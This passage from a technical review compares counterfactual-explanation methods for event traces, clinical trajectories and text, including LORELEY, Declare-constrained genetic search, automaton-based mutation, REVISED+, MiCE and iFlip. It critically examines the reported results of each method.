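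Suppose a model reads each patient's trace and predicts a short stay if triage is among the first three events, and a long stay otherwise. The first row below is the query, and each of the other two is the query with one event removed.

| Trace | Change | Prediction | Consent before triage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, wait, consent, triage, doctor | None | Long stay | Yes |
| Register, wait, triage, doctor | Consent deleted | Short stay | No |
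| Register, consent, triage, doctor | Wait deleted | Short stay | Yes |

Both edits change the prediction and have an edit distance of 1, but the first sends the patient to triage without consent, so the search needs another criterion to reject it.

### Keeping recorded sequences whole

A search can guard against invalid sequences by never editing the events within them. LORELEY, introduced by Huang, Metzger and Pohl in 2021, treats a case's whole sequence of activities as a single categorical feature. Its genetic search can change other attributes of a case or give it a different recorded sequence, but it can't delete a consent step from the middle of a sequence. If consent comes before triage in every recorded sequence, it also comes before triage in every candidate.

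LORELEY uses these candidates to train a decision tree that imitates the original model near the query, then derives the counterfactual from the tree. *Light into the Black Box*, a summary from paluno, the institute that developed the method, reports fidelity as high as 98%. Fidelity measures how closely the tree's predictions match the original model's. As with FlowCF's surrogate, checking the counterfactuals against the original model would catch any invalid ones.

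Hundogan, Lu and colleagues point out in *CREATED* (2023) that LORELEY only produces sequences already in the log. In the hospital example, it could return "register, consent, triage, doctor" only if another patient had followed exactly that path. This is a serious restriction when sequences rarely repeat. Buliga and colleagues used a log of building permits with 753 cases and 752 different sequences, where changing the sequence nearly always means copying another applicant's entire history.

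### Scoring new sequences by how likely they are

Hundogan and colleagues instead let a genetic search create new sequences and score how likely each one is. They tried several versions of each step:

| Step | Versions |
|---|---|
| First population | Random traces, traces sampled from the log's statistics, or recorded traces |
| Choice of parents | The best candidates, pairwise contests, or a draw weighted by score |
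| Crossover | Exchange a share of the events, all events after one point, or all events between two points |
| Mutation | Insert, change or delete events, with random attributes or attributes sampled from the log's statistics |
| Survivors | Three ways of ranking old and new candidates |

They dropped the mutation with random attributes after early tests because it often produced traces with a likelihood of zero. The three best of the remaining 135 combinations all started from recorded traces.

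Each candidate gets a viability score from 0 to 4, the sum of four parts worth up to 1 each. One part measures how far the prediction moves towards the desired outcome. Two others measure similarity and sparsity with a form of edit distance that counts swapping two neighbouring events as a single edit. The fourth, feasibility, estimates how likely the trace is. For the activities alone, it is

$$p(e_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(e_t\mid e_{t-1})$$

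where $p(e_t\mid e_{t-1})$ is the share of times that event $e_t$ directly follows event $e_{t-1}$ in the log. The full version also multiplies in the probability of each event's attributes, given its activity.

This formula is a first-order Markov model, which means that it looks back only one event. It can therefore miss the rule about consent. Suppose half the patients in the log follow the query's path and the other half follow "register, consent, wait, triage, doctor". Registration leads to a wait half the time, a wait leads to triage half the time, and triage always leads to the doctor. The trace without consent therefore gets

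$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac14$$

The legal edit, which deletes the wait, also has a probability of 1/4. Each of the two recorded paths has a probability of 1/8, because it has one more uncertain step. The formula therefore assigns a trace that breaks the rule twice the probability of either path recorded in the hospital.

Feasibility also falls as traces get longer. If every step in a 25-event trace has a probability of 0.8, the trace's feasibility, which is the product of those probabilities, is about 0.005. Making such a trace impossible would lower its viability by only 0.005 out of 4, which a small gain in similarity could easily outweigh. Hundogan and colleagues acknowledge that their feasibility measure is very sensitive to length.

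They tested the search on logs of loan applications, sepsis patients and traffic fines. The traces it built had a higher median viability than random traces, traces sampled from the log's statistics, and recorded traces picked at random. The highest median on any dataset was 2.94. They don't report the four parts of viability separately, so this figure could combine good scores for the prediction and the distance with a feasibility near zero.

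One of their examples concerns a cancelled loan application with 14 events. The counterfactual has 12 events and raises the amount from 5,000 to 7,000. It also removes the two cancellation events and ends with the customer accepting the offer. The sequence is plausible but explains little, because the trace already includes the outcome. On longer traces from this log, the model predicted every test case correctly, perhaps because those traces also included the outcome.

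### Adding rules to the genetic search

In 2024, Buliga and colleagues gave the search explicit rules. They wrote them in Declare, a language that describes a process as a list of constraints on its activities. For Bob's loan application, the rules are:

- The trace starts with "create application".
- "Submit documents" comes immediately after "create application".
- "Receive reminder" occurs at most once.

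A trace's compliance, called trace fitness, is the share of rules it satisfies. If Bob submits his documents first, then creates the application and continues as before, the trace breaks the first two of the three rules, so its fitness is 1/3. The search adds trace fitness to its objective, alongside the prediction, distance, sparsity and plausibility.

A term in the objective only discourages violations, so the researchers also changed how the search creates candidates. Ordinary crossover can break a rule even when both parents obey it. In the hospital example, combining the first two events of "register, wait, consent, triage, doctor" with the last three of "register, consent, wait, triage, doctor" produces "register, wait, wait, triage, doctor", which is missing consent.

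The crossover first copies every activity in the query that a rule mentions, keeping it in its original position. In Bob's case, this fixes events 1, 2 and 4. The parents supply events 3 and 5, but only with activities that don't trigger a rule. This excludes "create application", for example, because "submit documents" has to follow it.

Mutation also avoids inserting triggers. However, the published algorithm doesn't check which activity it is replacing, so it could change "submit documents" to something else and break the second rule. The 2025 method fixes this problem.

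The 2024 experiments used 15 prediction tasks drawn from five sources of real data, covering loans, building permits, sepsis patients and legal complaints. The baselines were DiCE's genetic search and a multi-objective search, which looks for good trade-offs between objectives instead of adding them into one score. Overall, the versions with rules produced counterfactuals that followed the rules more often and stayed closer to the query, but they took longer to run. Adding rules reduced the variety of counterfactuals from DiCE's search and increased it for the multi-objective search.

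All the final counterfactuals were valid because Buliga and colleagues checked the model's prediction at the end. They measured compliance using the same rules that they built the new versions to follow, so the gain in compliance is not very surprising.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

Declare rules have an exact meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

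- $\mathsf{X}\,a$ means that there is a next event and it is $a$.
- $\mathsf{F}\,a$ means that $a$ occurs now or later in the trace.
- $a\;\mathsf{U}\;b$ means that $b$ occurs now or later, and that $a$ holds at every position before it.

The 2025 method uses a version for process traces, where each position holds exactly one activity. The hospital's rule becomes

$$(\neg\text{triage})\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{consent}$$

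The formula requires that no triage occur until consent does. It is slightly stricter than "triage only after consent" because it also requires consent to occur at some point.

The logic can express rules that don't depend on which events are adjacent. Buliga and colleagues describe an estate agency that always contacts a customer through the same channel. Part of its rule is $\neg(\mathsf{F}\,\text{phone}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\text{sms})$, which forbids a trace with both a phone call and a text message, however far apart they are.

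Software can convert any such formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads one event at a time and keeps track of its current state. The automaton for the hospital's rule has three states:

| Current state | Next event is consent | Next event is triage | Next event is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent yet | Consent given | Rule broken | No consent yet |
| Consent given | Consent given | Consent given | Consent given |
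| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

Every trace starts in the state "no consent yet" and obeys the rule if it ends in "consent given". In the query, the registration and wait events leave the state unchanged. The consent event then changes it to "consent given", where it stays.

The software builds the automaton once, before the search. In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Buliga and colleagues note that it is often much smaller in practice.

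### Which mutations does the automaton allow?

The 2025 method has two forms of mutation. The stricter one, aPriori, never changes or inserts an activity that the rule mentions. In the hospital example, it keeps consent and triage unchanged and changes only the other events. The second form, Online, allows a replacement only if it takes the automaton to the same state as the original event did. Both forms also require that the new activity has occurred at that position somewhere in the log.

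Suppose Online mutates the second event of the query, the wait. The original event left the automaton in "no consent yet".

| Replacement for the wait | State after it | Does Online allow it? | Does the whole trace obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | No consent yet | Yes | Yes |
| Triage | Rule broken | No | No |
| Consent | Consent given | No | Yes |

The blood test is safe because the automaton continues as before, but triage is unsafe because no later event can repair the violation. Buliga and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rule before mutation, it still obeys it afterwards. They prove a similar result for crossover when the query obeys the rule.

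The last row shows the method's disadvantage. Putting consent second would give "register, consent, consent, triage, doctor", which obeys the rule, but Online rejects it because the automaton reaches "consent given" one event earlier than in the original sequence. Online also can't replace the original consent, since no other activity moves the automaton from "no consent yet" to "consent given".

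The first consent therefore stays third in every trace that these operators create from the query. Triage can't come before fourth, and the model always predicts a long stay. The trace "register, consent, triage, wait, doctor" has the same length, obeys the rule and gets the desired prediction, but the search can find it only if it is already in the initial population. Where possible, the method fills that population with recorded traces near the query.

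This restriction comes from the mutation and crossover operators, not from the logic. The automaton can read a changed trace from start to finish and accept it if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Mutate-And-Retry, one of the baselines in the 2025 tests, for example, mutates a trace, checks the result against the rule and tries again until the trace passes.

### Compliance, distance and running time

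Buliga and colleagues tested the methods on two real logs of loan applications, from 2012 and 2017, and an artificial log of insurance claims. The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They took 15 traces from each test set. They cut the loan traces off after 20 to 35 events and the claim traces after 7 to 16, then asked for 5 to 20 counterfactuals per trace. They also varied coverage, the share of the log's activities that the rules mention.

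In the table, the first number is the average distance (the share of positions that differ from the query), and the second is the running time in seconds.

| Log | Coverage | Plain genetic search | Mutate-And-Retry | aPriori | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10% | 0.48, 2.5 | 0.50, 4.7 | 0.50, 4.4 | 0.50, 4.1 |
| Claims | 50% | 0.41, 3.4 | 0.27, 9.8 | 0.22, 4.8 | 0.27, 5.2 |
| Loans 2012 | 10% | 0.54, 25 | 0.50, 90 | 0.47, 12 | 0.50, 17 |
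| Loans 2012 | 50% | 0.55, 535 | 0.20, 1,500 | 0.24, 451 | 0.30, 780 |
| Loans 2017 | 10% | 0.59, 29 | 0.50, 78 | 0.44, 57 | 0.50, 65 |
| Loans 2017 | 50% | 0.60, 288 | 0.17, 566 | 0.09, 261 | 0.18, 463 |

Plain genetic search has no safeguards against breaking the rules, but it complied with them in 80% to 99% of cases on average, depending on coverage. This is better than one might expect, perhaps partly because the search starts from recorded traces. At 80% compliance, though, about two in every ten counterfactuals a user receives can't happen.

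The printed objective may also have put the plain search at a disadvantage. Lower scores are better, yet the formula adds 0.5 when a trace complies. If the code does the same, the search was slightly biased toward traces that break the rules. The error would not affect aPriori or Online, whose operators preserve compliance whatever the score.

aPriori's short distances at 50% coverage follow largely from its design, so they are weak evidence of success. When the rules mention half of the activities, aPriori can't change any event that involves one of them. On the 2017 loans it altered only 9% of positions, compared with 44% at 10% coverage. Its counterfactuals also became much less varied, with the average difference between them falling from 0.44 to 0.11.

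Close counterfactuals are useful only if they are valid. The printed objective adds a penalty of 1 for an invalid candidate and at least 0.5 for each changed event. So a valid counterfactual with three changes scores worse than the unchanged query, before plausibility is counted. The search needs a separate check on the prediction, as in the 2024 experiments. Buliga and colleagues report that every method returned as many counterfactuals as requested, but they give no separate validity rate.

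The running times support building the rules into the search. Mutate-And-Retry was slower than aPriori in every test. On the 2012 loans at 50% coverage, it took 25 minutes and aPriori took 7.5. On the claims log, where traces are short, every method finished within ten seconds, so it would often be worth waiting a few seconds longer for a search that can move consent.

### Where do the rules come from?

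These guarantees are limited by the quality of the rules. Buliga and colleagues had no written rules for their 2024 experiments, so they mined rules from the training data. They required a support of 90%, or 99% for the sepsis patients, and discarded the traces that did not comply with the rules.

A rule mined in this way may describe a habit rather than a requirement. Suppose one patient in twenty arrives unconscious and enters triage before anyone can ask for consent. A search that enforces the rule would exclude a path the hospital uses, and a test that discards these patients would never reveal the mistake. The search can also break a real rule that nobody has written down or mined.

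A trace can also obey every rule and still be unlikely. The hospital's formula accepts "register, consent, triage, triage, triage" because it restricts only what happens before consent. More rules would exclude such traces but also increase coverage, leaving aPriori fewer events to change. Plausibility therefore needs its own measure. Buliga and colleagues use the distance to the nearest recorded trace, and Stevens and colleagues combine Declare rules with a generative model.

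The proof for crossover assumes that the query obeys the rules, so a query that breaks one is another problem. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, compute the smallest sets of changes that would make a trace satisfy a formula. For "register, triage, consent, doctor", any one of three changes is enough: removing triage from the second position, adding consent to the first, or adding consent to the second.

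The method explains why a trace breaks a rule, not why a model made a prediction, but it could still repair a query before a counterfactual search begins. The repair would need an extra condition that each position in the trace holds exactly one event, because the method's logic allows several or none. The method also keeps the trace's length fixed.

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) uses the same logic outside process data, to keep changes to a planning problem plausible.

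### Fixed lengths and past events

Both methods by Buliga and colleagues keep the query's length, so they can't make the simplest legal edit in the hospital example, which is to delete the wait. The method by Hundogan and colleagues can insert and delete events but doesn't enforce rules. The two approaches are compatible because an automaton can read a trace of any length. A search could insert or delete an event, run the automaton on the new trace and discard that trace if it breaks the rule. None of these experiments tested that combination.

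Advice on a running case must keep past events fixed. But the loan traces in the 2025 tests were unfinished applications, and the search could change events that had already happened.

An automaton makes it easy to change only future events. If a patient has registered and waited, the state is "no consent yet", so the next event can be consent or a blood test but not triage. The model would then have to evaluate a hypothetical continuation, including events the hospital might not be able to bring about.

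Later events also depend on earlier ones. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) describe a patient whose organ failure causes a cardiac arrest and then death. Removing only the cardiac arrest may change the model's prediction, but the patient would still have the organ failure that caused it. An ordering rule would not catch this, because the remaining events can still be in a legal order.

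Yaacov and colleagues therefore generate whole traces instead of editing events one at a time. They train a neural network on the log to predict the next event and use it to generate traces similar to the query. When a trace gets a different prediction from the query, they find the point after which every known trace with the same beginning also gets that different prediction. The events changed up to that point are a possible cause. If $n$ events were changed and no smaller set would be enough, each gets a score of $1/(1+n)$, so a single decisive event scores 1/2.

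The method produces a ranking of the query's events, not a counterfactual trace. It was tested on 22 datasets, with 100 generated traces per query added to the training data. For a neural network, the average time per explanation ranged from 0.03 seconds for traffic fines to more than nine minutes for a hospital log with traces of up to 1,814 events. The method was compared with LIME and SHAP, which also rank features, but not with a counterfactual search. Its generator learns the order of events from examples, and no automaton checks the traces it generates, so it could still produce one in which a patient enters triage without consent.

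## Can a generative model write the counterfactual sequence?

The genetic searches for event traces alter existing traces. A generative model can instead write a new trace from the first event to the last, so the new trace can differ in length from the query.

### One event at a time

A sequence decoder starts from a point in a latent space and produces events in order. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next event, based on the latent point and the events it has already produced. One option is an end marker, and the sequence stops when the decoder picks it.

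The hospital trace "register, wait, consent, triage, doctor" shows how this can change the length. Suppose the latent space has a single number, $z$, and after "register" the decoder gives "consent" a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4z}}$$

and "wait" the remaining probability. Every other step is certain: a wait leads to consent, consent to triage, triage to the doctor, and the doctor to the end marker. The decoder always picks the likeliest event.

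| $z$ | Probability of consent in second place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | Register, wait, consent, triage, doctor |
| −0.01 | 0.49 | Register, wait, consent, triage, doctor |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | Register, consent, triage, doctor |

At 0.01 the decoder has dropped the wait, which gives the legal counterfactual from the previous section.

A gradient search has trouble finding this trace. Moving $z$ from −1 to −0.01 doesn't change the generated trace, so the gradient of the prediction with respect to $z$ is zero over that range. Moving $z$ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes every position after the first.

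The search could pass the decoder's probabilities to the model instead of the chosen events. But at −0.01 the fifth position would be 51% doctor and 49% end marker, so the trace would be about half ended. Straight-through sampling avoids such mixtures, but its gradients are biased for sequences, as they are for tables.

### Small moves and large rewrites

An early choice can change many events, because every later choice depends on it. The effect of a small move in latent space also depends on where training has placed each sequence. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Educating Text Autoencoders* with five random strings of 50 zeros and ones. They made 100 noisy copies of each string and trained an autoencoder on them. The autoencoder reproduced every copy perfectly but mixed the five groups together in its latent space, so a short move could lead to a completely different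 string.

The paper also proves that any sufficiently powerful autoencoder of this type can place similar sequences far apart in its latent space. If the encoder can assign sequences to latent points in any way, every one-to-one assignment allows equally good reconstruction, so training does not favour putting similar sequences close together.

To fix this, they corrupted each input, for example by deleting random words, and trained the autoencoder to restore the original. Similar sequences often look alike after corruption, so the autoencoder does better if it places them close together. In the test with five strings, this separated the groups.

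A VAE can have the opposite problem. A strong decoder may predict each event so well from the earlier ones that it ignores the latent point, so moving the point doesn't change the generated sequence. Shen and colleagues warn that corrupting the inputs makes this worse in a VAE, so their remedy may not help the main method of this type for event logs.

### How REVISED+ works

That method is REVISED+, which Stevens and colleagues built by adapting REVISE, the latent search for tables, to traces. It works in four steps:

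1. An algorithm called iBCM mines the log for Declare patterns. It collects the rules that every trace obeys and the extra rules that every trace with the desired outcome obeys.
2. A VAE built from LSTM networks learns to reconstruct the traces, with a penalty for breaking the rules common to all of them.
3. As in REVISE, the search starts at the query's latent point and takes gradient steps that lower a loss on the decoded trace.
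4. At each step, the search saves the decoded trace if its predicted probability passes a threshold and it obeys the desired outcome's rules. It stops at an iteration limit.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{hinge}}+\lambda_2\big(\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\big)+\lambda_3 L_{\text{rules}}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the query and the decoded trace.

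The distance term compares the traces position by position, so it still discourages early insertions. As printed, the rule term counts violations, and a count has no useful gradient. Unless the code uses a smoother version, the rules affect only which traces the search saves.

Stevens and colleagues rely on the decoder to keep the search in dense regions of the data, close to the kinds of trace the log contains. However, the loss has no term that keeps the latent point within the part of the latent space the decoder was trained on, so the search can leave it.

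The rules for the desired outcome also add information that doesn't come from the explained model. In one hospital task, the desired outcome is that a sepsis patient avoids intensive care. Every such patient in the data was admitted to a normal ward after registration, so every counterfactual must include that admission after registration. If a query lacked it, REVISED+ would have to add it even if that event had no effect on the model's prediction.

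### Results on nine logs

The nine logs cover loan applications (one log), building permits (five) and sepsis patients (three prediction tasks). The baseline, REVISE+, is the same method without rules. A counterfactual counts as plausible here if it breaks no Declare rule.

| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Search iterations that gave a counterfactual | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Plausible counterfactuals, all nine logs | 44% | 48% |
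| Plausible counterfactuals, seven logs | 57% | 56% |
| Edit distance, seven logs | 30.3 | 30.8 |

The paper reports an average plausibility of 55.8% for REVISED+, but its results on the nine logs average 48.2%. The whole gain over REVISE+ comes from two logs on which REVISE+ found no plausible counterfactuals. Adding the rules raised plausibility on three of the other seven logs and lowered it on four.

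Validity usually measures how many queries received a counterfactual. The first row doesn't show this, because one query could account for many successful iterations while another had none.

The counterfactuals are also far from the queries. Across the seven logs, REVISED+ counterfactuals averaged about 35 events and were about 31 edits from the query, so the method rewrote most of each trace.

Another measure casts doubt on the claim about dense regions. For each counterfactual, Stevens and colleagues found the five nearest recorded traces and checked how many had the outcome the model predicted for the counterfactual. On five of the nine logs, fewer than a third of these traces did.

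Their detailed example is the 19-entry hospital trace mentioned earlier, from a sepsis patient who the model predicts will need intensive care. The eight counterfactuals contain many measurements of white blood cells and of CRP, a marker of inflammation. Stevens and colleagues suggest that this may point to a need for more frequent tests. But the original trace already has ten of these tests, and the counterfactuals have between eight and twelve.

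A more consistent difference is that the patient entered the normal ward twice, while all eight counterfactuals include only one admission there. Deleting the second admission from the query and running the model again would show whether that alone changes the prediction.

### Forecasting a different course of events

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, use "counterfactual" to mean a forecast under a given condition, rather than an explanation of a model's prediction. Their method, CLEF, takes a history of continuous measurements, such as a patient's blood tests, and forecasts them under a condition such as a drug or an operation. The paper was earlier titled *Controllable Sequence Editing for Counterfactual Generation*.

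The user chooses when the condition takes effect. An immediate edit applies it now and forecasts the next measurement, while a delayed edit applies it at a later date and skips directly to that date. Neither edit changes the recorded history.

CLEF learns a multiplier for each measurement and applies it to the latest value:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{future}}=c\odot x_{\text{latest}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each measurement has its own multiplier. If a patient's glucose is 200 and its multiplier is 0.5, the forecast is 100. The measurements are continuous and the user supplies the condition, so no step has to round a mixture to one category.

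Li and colleagues tested CLEF on eight datasets covering cells, patients and shop sales. CLEF reduced the average absolute error by 16% for immediate edits and 27% for delayed ones, compared with the same networks without the multipliers. But simple linear models did better than all the neural networks for delayed edits on cell data.

Li and colleagues also halved the glucose multipliers of patients with type 1 diabetes. The forecasts then looked more like the records of healthy people, partly as a direct result of the edit. The forecasts also showed lower white blood cell counts, which the researchers consider consistent with the disease.

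CLEF forecasts what would happen to a patient and doesn't explain a classifier. The evidence that its forecasts are right is forecast error, plus assumptions about cause and effect when nobody can observe the alternative. A counterfactual explanation is right if it changes the classifier's prediction, whatever would happen to the patient. A sequence can therefore meet one standard but not the other, as when an explanation changes the prediction by describing a treatment that would fail.

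### Replacing words in a text

Researchers have studied text more than any other discrete sequence. Many of their methods choose which words to change and then replace them. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes simple versions that look up antonyms in a dictionary and later ones that use a language model to generate the replacements.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced an early example of gap-filling. MiCE calculates the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each word's embedding and masks the words with the largest gradients. T5, a language model, then uses the remaining text and the desired label to fill the gaps. It can fill a gap with more or fewer words than were masked, so the length of the text can change.

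In each round, MiCE tries four amounts of masking and samples 15 replacements for each amount. It runs the classifier on every result and stops when one gets the desired label, or after three rounds. Like gradient-ranked swaps, MiCE uses the gradient only to suggest where to edit.

Ross and colleagues compared gradient masking with random masking on film reviews, newsgroup posts and multiple-choice reading questions. Edit size is the number of word edits divided by the length of the original text.

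| Task | Success, gradient | Edit size, gradient | Success, random | Edit size, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 100% | 26% |
| Newsgroups | 99% | 26% | 97% | 38% |
| Reading questions | 92% | 33% | 80% | 44% |

Gradients mostly made the edits smaller. On film reviews, MiCE succeeded 99.4% of the time even when T5 never received a label, but it changed 37% of the text. MiCE makes many attempts and checks each one, so it can succeed often with little information about the classifier.

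### Counterfactuals from large language models

A large language model can write a counterfactual from a prompt, without masks. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses this to explain a separate classifier, BERT. The method runs BERT on each attempt and asks the language model to try again, with feedback, until an attempt changes BERT's prediction.

The table compares iFlip with FIZLE, an earlier method that prompts only once. Both use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and iFlip's feedback is a written critique from the same model. Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

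| Task | Label changed, FIZLE | Similarity, FIZLE | Label changed, iFlip | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| News topics | 42% | 0.71 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Inference, premise edited | 40% | 0.90 | 57% | 0.82 |
| Inference, hypothesis edited | 53% | 0.93 | 68% | 0.86 |

In the inference tasks, BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These tasks are harder because swapping a few emotional words isn't enough to change the label. The success rates count any change of label, so they may overstate how often the text reached the requested label. On news topics, iFlip's higher success rate came with much larger changes in meaning.

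In other studies, the language model generates counterfactuals for its own predictions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, prompted ten open models to classify a text, edit it so that their answer would change, and then classify the edited version. The edits changed the answer between 3% and 96.5% of the time, and this success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

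The prompt affected both the size of the edits and their success rate. Asking Llama 70B to list the important words in a film review before editing it reduced the edit distance from 12% to 8% of the longer text and raised the success rate from 82% to 89%. For Qwen 72B, the same prompt reduced the distance from 22% to 11% but lowered the success rate from 94% to 83%. This prompt had a higher success rate than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 comparisons by Kalyvas and colleagues, although they conclude that it lowers success.

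With the prompt that asks for important words, Llama 1B changed only 17% of the text on average, but succeeded 3.5% of the time.

### The classifier's boundary or the generator's habits?

Like the generators for tables, a language model can make changes that don't matter to the classifier. Suppose a classifier rejects any film review that contains the word "dull" and ignores everything else. A language model might turn "a dull plot, weak acting and a cheap set" into "a gripping plot, superb acting and a lavish set". Replacing "dull" is enough to change the prediction, and the other two edits reflect only how the language model writes a favourable review.

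Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make a similar point with images in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They used three methods to change a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three results were 7s, although one was almost identical to the original 9. REVISE produced the most convincing 7, but that may be due more to its generator than to the classifier.

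One proposal is to measure how far a counterfactual lies from inputs that the classifier itself associates with the desired label. A sampler generates those inputs by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the classifier's score for that label, adding a little noise each time. This doesn't need a separate generator, but the adjustments are continuous, so for event traces the sampler would need to swap whole events instead.

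Agreement with human annotators is weaker evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how many of a model's edits fell on words that annotators had marked as important. If a classifier relies on the director's name but annotators didn't mark it, a good counterfactual should change the name and would score badly on this measure.

Tests of iFlip's feedback suggest that much of its success comes from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues gave a smaller language model, OLMo2-7B, no feedback, randomly selected words presented as important, or the words that SHAP identified as important to BERT.

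| Task | No feedback | Random words | SHAP words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| News topics | 74.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Inference, premise edited | 50.8% | 67.2% | 58.7% |
| Inference, hypothesis edited | 77.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% |

Randomly chosen words did better than words chosen with SHAP on three of the four tasks. Information about BERT did help in another comparison, where pointing to the most important words instead of the least important reduced editing by 11%.

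Wang and colleagues also consider it an advantage when a counterfactual written for one classifier works on another. Such counterfactuals are useful as training data, but an edit that works on every classifier does little to explain any one of them.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three datasets of fewer than 2,000 inputs each, covering every combination of values for two to four features. They ran each language model on every input to find its exact decision boundary, then measured how much farther its counterfactuals were from the original input than the nearest valid one.

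When Mayne and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for counterfactuals, it always changed its own prediction, but on house prices it overshot by 42% of the greatest distance in the dataset. To get a prediction above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an extreme choice works wherever the decision boundary lies. When they asked for the smallest change instead, only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid, and those overshot by 1% to 2%. Newer models may do better, and the same test could be used to check.

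*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers to altered questions. In one condition, GPT-3.5 acted as the judge, and seeing the explanation raised its share of correct predictions from 48% to 71%. This gain came from attempting more of the questions, 94% instead of 62%, since its accuracy on those it attempted fell slightly, from 77% to 76%.

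Mayne and colleagues' method would also work for short event traces. With four activities and at most five events, there are only 1,364 possible traces, so a researcher could run the classifier on all of them and compare each generated counterfactual with the nearest valid one.

For longer traces, a researcher could keep the same generator and queries but swap the classifier. One classifier might predict a short hospital stay when triage comes early, and another when the patient has few blood tests. Counterfactuals that describe the classifier should move triage earlier for the first and remove blood tests for the second. If the generator makes both changes every time, its output reflects what short stays look like in the log, and the user can't tell which change the classifier responds to.
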